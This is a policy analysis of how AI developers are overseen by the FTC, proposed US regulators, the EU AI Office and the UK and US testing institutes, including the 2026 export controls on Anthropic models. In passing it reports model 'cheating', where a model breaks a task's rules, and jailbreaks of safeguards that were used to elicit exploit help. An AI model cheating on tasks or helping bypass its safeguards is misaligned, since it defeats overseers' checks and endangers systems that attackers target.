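The FTC can already enforce some safety commitments. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and a developer that publishes a safety framework and secretly ignores it may well be deceiving the public. For a first breach of the general ban on deception, the FTC usually obtains an order, and can seek fines only if the company then disobeys it. FTC cases can still involve much larger sums than the state AI laws, which set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation. The U.S. Supreme Court noted a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025, but that judgment rested on a specific law about online subscriptions.

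In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC's chairman is also a vice chair of the president's AI task force. He therefore helps run an investigation of the companies while advising on government policy towards them, and the president can dismiss him from both positions.

The investigation shows that the FTC is willing to look into powerful companies, but not that it is independent of the president. An agency the president closely controlled would also investigate developers if he wanted it to or did not mind. The chairman's second post does not prove that anyone has interfered. Agency heads often sit on government task forces, and the post may give the FTC technical advice it would otherwise lack.

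The outcome may be just as ambiguous. If the FTC closes the investigation without action, the evidence may have been weak or the White House may have asked it to stop. A large penalty could reflect a serious breach or a company's quarrel with the administration. Comparing how the FTC treats two developers with similar conduct but different relations with the White House would be more informative, as would a decision that went against the president's stated policy. The commission could make these comparisons easier by publishing its reasons when it closes a case.

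With two commissioners, both from the same party, the FTC also gives outsiders less information about its decisions. A commissioner from the other party could previously publish a dissent explaining why the majority had been too lenient or too harsh. Dissents have no legal force, but they helped outsiders decide what to examine.

### What Congress can still protect

Several proposals for a federal AI regulator rely on the kind of commission that the Court has just weakened. For example, after Slaughter the president could dismiss any commissioner of ControlAI's planned licensing agency, even though the commissioners would serve staggered terms and be balanced by party.

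As substitutes for removal protections, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can require Senate confirmation for more officials, set procedures that an agency must follow, and require a quorum or a supermajority before the agency acts. Under a supermajority rule, the president's party would need at least one vote from the other party. The rule would have to count all seats, including empty ones, or the president could avoid it by dismissing the other party's members.

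When such a commission cannot act, the consequences depend on whether the law requires developers to get a licence. If it does, a president who dismisses commissioners and leaves their seats empty also stops new models from being approved, which gives developers a reason to want the seats filled. If developers are free to release models unless someone objects, an empty commission benefits any developer with something to hide. A quorum rule would therefore suit a licensing agency much better than an enforcement agency, although a licensing agency without a quorum would also delay useful and safe models.

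*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum standards for AI developers' safety frameworks. The regulator's own examiners would check the frameworks and the developers' compliance. The blueprint would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no rule about who can dismiss the regulator's head and relies on other protections. It would also allow the whole task to go to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will.

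| Protection | What ARI proposes | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure money | Dedicated funding for government examiners | The regulator's head could ask for less or leave posts empty |
| Fees | Developers pay private verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs | The fees do not pay for the regulator itself |
| Expertise | Special hiring and pay powers for examiners | No required qualifications for the regulator's head |
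| Reporting | Quarterly filings on how far AI automates a developer's research, and a yearly public summary | Most of each filing stays confidential |
| Court review | An emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it | Courts can stop excessive action more easily than they can cure inaction |
| State enforcement | States can set stricter rules than the federal ones | Few states have staff who can test frontier models |
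| Private verifiers | Accredited firms check compliance once enough of them exist | The government decides who keeps accreditation |

Independent funding gives an agency limited protection when the president can replace the person who spends the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funding from the Federal Reserve, so it does not need a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025, its new acting head told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. Multi-year funding would still help protect an AI regulator from a hostile Congress or from developers, but Congress would also have to set a minimum number of examinations.

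ARI's best idea is to put some of the protection into the rules themselves. The law would name five areas of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the regulator could not remove any of them. It could update its technical standards but could never lower the margin of safety. A president who installed a lenient regulator would therefore have to persuade Congress to change the law, or rely on the regulator not to enforce it. Lax enforcement would be easier, because courts rarely order the government to pursue a particular company, and Roberts listed the choice of whom to sue among the president's core powers.

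Second opinions would make lax enforcement easier to notice. In the first phase of ARI's plan, only government examiners would check developers. Later, a private verifier chosen by the developer would check them too, and eventually the government would assign a second verifier. A large difference between two assessments would prompt a review. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, and ARI would also limit how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer. But the regulator would conduct the review, so someone else, such as a state attorney general, would also need to see the results.

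The examiners would use the methods of the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of large banks, but ARI would not have the governors' tenure. Congress could not safely add it, because supervising companies is the part of the Federal Reserve's work for which the Court left protection from removal most in doubt.

Presidential control does not necessarily make oversight lenient. ARI writes that the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models under unspecified criteria. ARI is arguing for legislation, so it has a reason to stress the disorder of the present system. If ARI is right, though, developers face a strict overseer whose demands they cannot predict, and published standards with quick access to a court would help them as well as the public. The blueprint would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would let Congress fix mistakes,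 but the FDA's five-yearly renewals show that a deadline can also give companies a chance to bargain.

### Enforcers whom the president cannot dismiss

Slaughter concerns the president's control of federal officials, so it does not affect elected state officials such as attorneys general. ARI would let compliance with a federal rule replace compliance with a state rule only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would be less favorable to the states. Before the ruling, Congress could have offered the states a federal commission whose members the president could not freely remove, in exchange for giving up state enforcement. It can now offer only a commission that answers to the president, so the states would give up more in such a trade.

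Congress might also create a body that tests models and reports the results but has no power to punish. Roberts wrote that some offices hold no executive power, and cited an earlier ruling that distinguished bringing lawsuits from gathering information for Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already works this way. Its head serves a single fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove that person early. Such an AI evaluator could report frankly on a model that the White House wanted released. It would deter developers only if a state, a court or the public acted on its reports. Congress could still cut its budget.

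Calling a body private would be less likely to work. Members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board lost their protection from removal despite the board's private status, because it exercised government power. A genuinely private verifier or an industry-run standards body could choose its own leaders and give them secure contracts. Its independence from the companies would depend on who paid it and who could revoke its right to operate.

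Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a federal AI agency modeled on aviation safety regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is part of the Department of Transportation and has never been an independent commission. Its head has a five-year term but no protection from removal. Michael Whitaker left that post when Trump took office in January 2025, little more than a year into his term. The FAA's power comes mainly from the rule that an airliner cannot carry passengers until the agency has certified its design. Taxes on tickets and fuel provide much of its money, though Congress decides how much it can spend.

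An agency on this model would lose little from Slaughter, because it would not rely on secure tenure. But aviation shows the danger of letting manufacturers do too much of the checking. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed Boeing for concealing information and the FAA for weak supervision.

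The National Transportation Safety Board is a second aviation body that would be worth copying. It investigates crashes and publishes its findings, but cannot punish airlines or manufacturers. It can therefore criticise the FAA as well as the companies. Its members have fixed terms and statutory protection from removal, though Trump dismissed one in May 2025. Slaughter left open whether Congress can protect investigators of this kind. For AI, an investigator whom the president could not dismiss would be most valuable after an incident involving a model that the government had approved.

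## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union (EU) made its own executive, the European Commission, responsible for overseeing frontier developers, whereas most American proposals would create a separate agency. The AI Act of 2024 assigns the work to the Commission's AI Office, but the definition reproduced with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore makes any decision to issue an order or a fine.

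The Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among these risks. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

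### Who controls the office

The AI Office is a directorate within the Commission's digital department. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, was already a Commission official when she took over in 2024. The Commission appoints its directors, and EU staff rules let it move any official to another post of the same grade, or retire senior managers early, "in the interest of the service". A director who was moved would keep a job and a salary but lose control of AI enforcement. The office would probably score 0 for protection from dismissal on Gilardi's index.

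The commissioners above the director have more protection, at least from national governments. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, and they serve five-year terms. The European Parliament can dismiss all of them together by a two-thirds vote, and the Commission's president can make any one of them resign. These rules would help the AI Office resist pressure from national governments, but they don't separate it from the Commission's own policies on trade and industry.

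*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares three designs for oversight. The Commission has the most control when oversight sits inside it and the least when a separate agency is in charge. The paper favours a hybrid, with a Commission department working alongside one or more agencies at arm's length. In 2023 the European Parliament had asked for an independent AI office with its own legal personality, but the final Act did not create one. Since its *Meroni* ruling of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the EU can give agencies. This was a reason for caution, because deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell takes a lot of discretion.

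The office is funded from the EU budget, which the European Parliament and national governments agree each year. No developer can threaten to withhold this funding, but the office has no guaranteed minimum. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, about half of them in its regulation and compliance team (34) and its AI safety team (38). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

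### What the Act asks of national governments

The Act sets a formal standard of independence for national authorities but not for the AI Office. *Article 70* requires each member state to name at least one authority to police AI products on its market and at least one to supervise the bodies that certify them. These authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them adequate money and expert staff, and report to the Commission every two years on whether they have done so.

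Article 70 of the AI Act sets a much weaker standard than the "complete independence" that EU law requires for data protection authorities, because it has no minimum term and no protection from dismissal. Italy's 2025 AI law, for example, made the national cybersecurity agency the main supervisor of AI products. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss that agency's head, while the members of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, are much harder to remove.

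Governments had until 2 August 2025 to choose their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing or had not put their choice into law. The delay matters less for frontier developers than for other companies, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. It also supervises products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot.

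### From a question to a fine

The Commission has four main powers over developers, under *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and anything else it needs to assess compliance | It must state the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk; it must first consult a board of member states |
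| Corrective measures | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To require safeguards, it needs an evaluation that raised serious, substantiated concern |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent, and the developer has had a chance to respond |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets out how the European Commission evaluates AI models. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. METR and Redwood Research had much less access when they investigated OpenAI.

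In an emergency, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer seems at first sight to have broken the Act. A government that learned of the biological weapons result three weeks before launch could use this power to stop the release in Europe. None of the three American state laws provides such a power.

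The fines are also much larger than the American ones. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion dollars could be fined up to 600 million, compared with 1 million for a first violation in California. If holding back a model would cost 40 million, as in the earlier example, the maximum fine would deter a breach when the combined chance of discovery, truthful reporting and enforcement was above about 7 per cent. But the Commission has to weigh the gravity and duration of a breach, so a first fine would probably be well below the maximum. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

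### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used these powers about three weeks after receiving them. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

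One set of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Many of them had not published the training data summary that the Act requires, or had ignored informal questions.

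Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission sent no safety request to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French developer Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request before a fine. The developers' answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how candid they were.

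The requests fit the European Commission's stated preference for informal talks. Its guidance for companies calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This is sensible for an office with a few dozen staff that supervises some of the world's richest companies. An official who needs a technical explanation may get it faster over a call than through lawyers. But dialogue leaves little public record and makes the office depend on the companies' goodwill. If a developer avoids a formal request because it talks to the office regularly, outsiders cannot tell whether it has resolved the officials' concerns or just built a good relationship with them.

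In a letter sent before August, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models because, by her count, only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

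The office can also learn of breaches from outside. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. Those companies know a lot about how the models behave, but a developer could punish them for complaining by raising prices or cutting off access. In April, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked the Commission to keep complainants' names confidential. In November, its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, which addressed a second set of draft rules covering AI systems, again asked for more protection for people who give the Commission information.

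### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta said in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Signing the Code gives a company an agreed way to show that it has met its legal duties, but does not change those duties. Meta, which did not sign, has to persuade the Commission in another way. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account the commitments a company made under the Code.

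The Code asks each signatory to write a safety framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk, so developers set many of the thresholds by which officials judge them, as they do in California. But signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, and of any update, within five working days. Officials can therefore see when a developer changes a threshold, soon after it happens, and ask why. An attorney general in the United States cannot count on being able to do this. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

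### The scientific panel and outside experts

The office is small enough to need outside help. The Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the office's lead scientific adviser.

The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, or ask it to demand information from a developer, but the Commission decides whether to act. The panel's influence therefore comes mostly from how awkward it would be for the Commission if the public learned it had ignored 60 experts. Members also serve short terms of two years, and the Commission both chooses them and can decline to reappoint them.

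The Commission can appoint other experts to test models on its behalf. Uuk (2026) criticized the draft rules for these appointments in detail in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute. The draft required the Commission to consider an expert's ties to AI companies, including contracts over the previous 12 months. Uuk pointed out that the EU's medicines agency considers its experts' industry jobs over the previous three years, and that its food safety agency makes experts declare interests from the previous five. The draft also left out research grants, free computing and seats on advisory boards, any of which could make an evaluator reluctant to offend a developer.

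Uuk's own proposal was looser at first but stricter later. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from an AI company, because so few other people can do the work. After that, conflicting ties to any developer in the previous year would disqualify them. Experts could have no ties to developers while they served, and could not join one for a year afterwards.

The final regulation moved part of the way.

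| Issue | Uuk's criticism or proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring interests | The draft did not require it | Every expert must make a declaration |
| Past contracts | Automatic exclusion for conflicts in the past 12 months, from August 2028 | The Commission takes into account at least the past 12 months |
| Ties during the appointment | None with any developer | The expert must "remain independent" |
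| Losing independence | The Commission must end the appointment | The Commission may end it |
| Working for a developer afterwards | Banned for 12 months | No ban |

The Commission kept its discretion on almost every point, which may be unavoidable for now. METR and Apollo Research are among the most experienced evaluators, and both made agreements with OpenAI in 2026. A strict rule on contracts could exclude them, while the final text lets the Commission decide whether such an agreement matters. The lack of a rule on later jobs is harder to defend. Such a rule might have deterred some candidates, but it would not have reduced the number of people qualified on the day of appointment.

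Developers can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the final decision. Developers therefore do not choose their evaluators, nor do they pay them.

### A fee on large platforms

The EU could also charge developers for their own supervision, as it does with online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year it estimates the cost and divides it among the companies in proportion to their users. No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income for the previous year. The first year's fees came to about 45 million euros.

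Suppose supervision costs 50 million euros and one company has a fifth of all users, so its share is 10 million. If its net income was 8 billion, the cap limits its fee to 4 million and the other companies cover the remaining 6 million. A company that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left profitable companies with a disproportionate share.

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in the EU's General Court and won in September 2025, on a point of procedure. The decisions that billed each company also set out the Commission's method for counting users. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a kind of general rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block. It annulled the decisions but kept their effects in place for up to 12 months to give the Commission time to replace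 them. The Commission called this a purely formal correction and said it would adopt the method as a delegated act and then issue new decisions.

The judgments left the principle of the fee intact, but the cases showed that companies will sue over the details of a formula even when the sums are tiny for them. Legislators who want a levy should therefore put those details in the law.

The AI Act has no such levy, and the nearest proposals would not create one. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 include fees for companies whose high-risk AI systems it would test before sale, but these would cover only the individual tests, not supervision as a whole. The pooled funds described earlier would pay evaluators rather than a regulator.

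The DSA's formula would also work badly for AI because it caps the fee based on net income. OpenAI has spent more than it earned for years, so it would have paid nothing. If the cap were 0.05 per cent of turnover, a developer with 20 billion euros in sales would pay up to 10 million euros a year, enough to fund a sizeable team of testers.

### Trade and industrial policy

American officials have accused the EU of using its digital rules to take money from American companies. When the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under a different law in 2026, President Trump said the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price". European campaigners worry that the Commission will go easy on developers to avoid a trade war.

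The Commission responds that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business on its territory, and that its rules apply to every company wherever it is based. Its record only partly supports this. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Commission had held back a fine on Google's advertising business after the trade commissioner objected, while the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the fine, of almost 3 billion euros, a few days later. Trade seems to have affected when the Commission imposed the fine but not whether it did, although outsiders cannot know whether it affected the amount. A different department ran that case, but the same group of commissioners would have to approve a fine on an AI developer.

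Industrial policy creates a subtler conflict. Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, has to help Europe build its own AI industry as well as enforce the Act, and so does the AI Office. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models like Mistral's. The Commission has a reason to be lenient with Mistral if it wants a European rival to OpenAI, and with all developers if it wants American data centres.

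In the German data protection case, the Court of Justice worried that a government might spare companies it relied on. The same concern applies to the AI Office, although the ruling does not bind it. The Commission can fairly reply that it answers to the European Parliament and that a developer can challenge any fine in court. Judicial review protects developers well against a fine meant to help a European competitor, but it does little to prevent leniency.

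The most direct test of the charge would be to compare how the office treats Mistral and an American developer with similar safeguards. Nobody outside the Commission can do this at present, because the Commission has not named the developers that received its safety questions. Uuk asked it to publish summaries of its evaluations, with trade secrets removed, which outsiders could compare once the office starts testing models.

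## The British and American AI testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also use public money to test frontier models, but unlike the AI Office, they cannot demand information, order changes or impose fines. Like METR and Apollo Research, they see a model before release only if its developer agrees.

### Two institutes without a statute

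The British government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration created an American institute with the same name that November, under an executive order that President Trump later revoked. No act of Parliament or Congress defines what either institute does, so each government can change its institute's name and purpose without legislation.

Both governments renamed their AI testing institutes in 2025. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that AISI would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute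 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department wanted CAISI to make American companies more competitive and guard against foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

These changes seem to have affected the testing less than the names suggest. Kyle said AISI's work would stay the same. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that two people familiar with CAISI said in July 2026 that it was still doing the testing and research it had done under Biden.

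The next table also draws on Mint's *AI oversight*, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department |
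| Regular budget | About £66 million a year, from £240 million granted in 2025 | $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Extra money | £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million loan, split over two years |
| Head in autumn 2026 | Henry de Zoete | No permanent director; the head of NIST is acting |
| Latest name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

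AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and almost six times the funding, according to Transformer. ABC News puts the funding ratio at about eight to one, probably because it leaves out the loan.

Developers give both institutes access to their models under voluntary agreements, and no law requires them to. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

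### What public money has bought

Neither institute charges developers for its tests, so neither loses income when it reports a problem. Some of their findings have led developers to make changes. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a way to bypass them. Both accounts come from the developers themselves. Fixing a flaw also costs a developer far less than holding back a model.

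AISI has continued to find weaknesses. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. Neither institute is funded by industry fees, so the source of their money cannot explain the difference. AISI's larger budget probably helps, but AISI may also have had better access, or the developers may have left out some of CAISI's work.

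The institutes also publish findings. AISI has studied "cheating", in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks the task's explicit rules. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports AISI's conclusion that cheating could become more damaging and harder to detect as models improve. That conclusion is unwelcome to the whole industry, but in it AISI does not accuse any one developer of breaking a commitment. CAISI's best-known critical report, from September 2025, found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. This finding suited a government that wanted to promote American AI, so the report is weak evidence that CAISI could publish one the White House disliked.

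Free access can also bring other kinds of dependence. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to provide the US government with computing power for testing and research, and staff to work alongside its evaluators. Both would help an institute with a budget of $10 million a year, but Anthropic could withdraw them. In Britain, the conflict of interest is in AISI's parent department. On the day the department renamed AISI, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. Its minister may therefore want Anthropic's investment, even though AISI does not need the company's money.

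### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new AI models before release. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Trump had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The final order requires no licence or clearance (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

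The order gave the leading technical role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems. NIST, CAISI's parent, is one of several other agencies involved. The NSA's director decides, with other officials, how to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and which models are capable enough for the scheme to cover. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says these tests are classified. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn from the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats all developers alike.

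### How Anthropic came to disable two models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had released one of the models, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It had given the other, Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

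The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (bypass their safeguards). It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Other public models could find the same flaws, and Anthropic thought that applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

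The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted all the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests. Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Anthropic also agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

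The quick settlement fits Anthropic's claim that the problem was narrow, but the government can fairly say that Anthropic fixed it only after the order. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could have hurt the sale.

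### OpenAI's delayed release

The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June it let the company begin a limited preview, so OpenAI changed both the release date and who could use the model first. In the June order, the government justifies such reviews by saying that officials need time to assess what a new model could do in a cyberattack.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said the process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and developers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disliked the case-by-case approach and wanted the administration to write down a regular procedure. Clear rules would help developers plan and make it easier to see when officials had favoured one company over another.

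### CAISI's part in the decisions

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the export controls, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that this work had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle between people close to the president, including Sacks, the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. CAISI was also only peripherally involved in the decisions on GPT-5.6.

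CAISI had a clearer role in Anthropic's return. Fall held technical meetings with the company after the controls began, and CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department acted. But this account comes from Anthropic, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that same month.

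The export controls changed a developer's conduct within hours, much faster than an audit or a fine could. But nobody had published the level of risk that would trigger them. A developer can't comply with a standard it doesn't know, and it may put more effort into its relations with the White House than into its safeguards.

### What dependence on ministers has cost

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a report that officials acted when they realised where he had worked. A conflict of interest was a reasonable concern, since Burns would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models, but the government could have kept him out of those cases. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced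 him but resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The ban on publishing probably matters more than either departure, because a testing institute must rely on others to act on its findings. If only the White House receives them, deterrence depends on what the White House wants. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

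Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the ABC News report, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. AISI offers some support for this second view. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and Transformer judges AISI more influential within its government than CAISI is within its own. But an adviser needs the prime minister's confidence, which could make it harder for AISI to publish something embarrassing.

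A bill before Congress would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed in July that it could use more money to recruit experts who can earn more in industry. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish or redirect. To keep its findings from being withheld, Congress would also have to require CAISI to publish them.

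### When Washington limited British access

AISI's most visible setback came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

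Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to certain American organisations. De Zoete acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but noted that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. British officials played down the dispute, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

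On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so it was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan was confident access would continue but warned that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

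The American request had a security reason: a model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous to share before the owners of vulnerable systems have fixed them. But the request also delayed a second opinion from experienced testers. While CAISI was publishing nothing, AISI was one of the few public bodies that could tell people outside the US government about a new American model.

### Proposals for a British regulator

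In 2024 the British government planned a bill that would make developers' voluntary commitments legally binding and give AISI more distance from ministers by making it an arm's-length body. It had not introduced the bill by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

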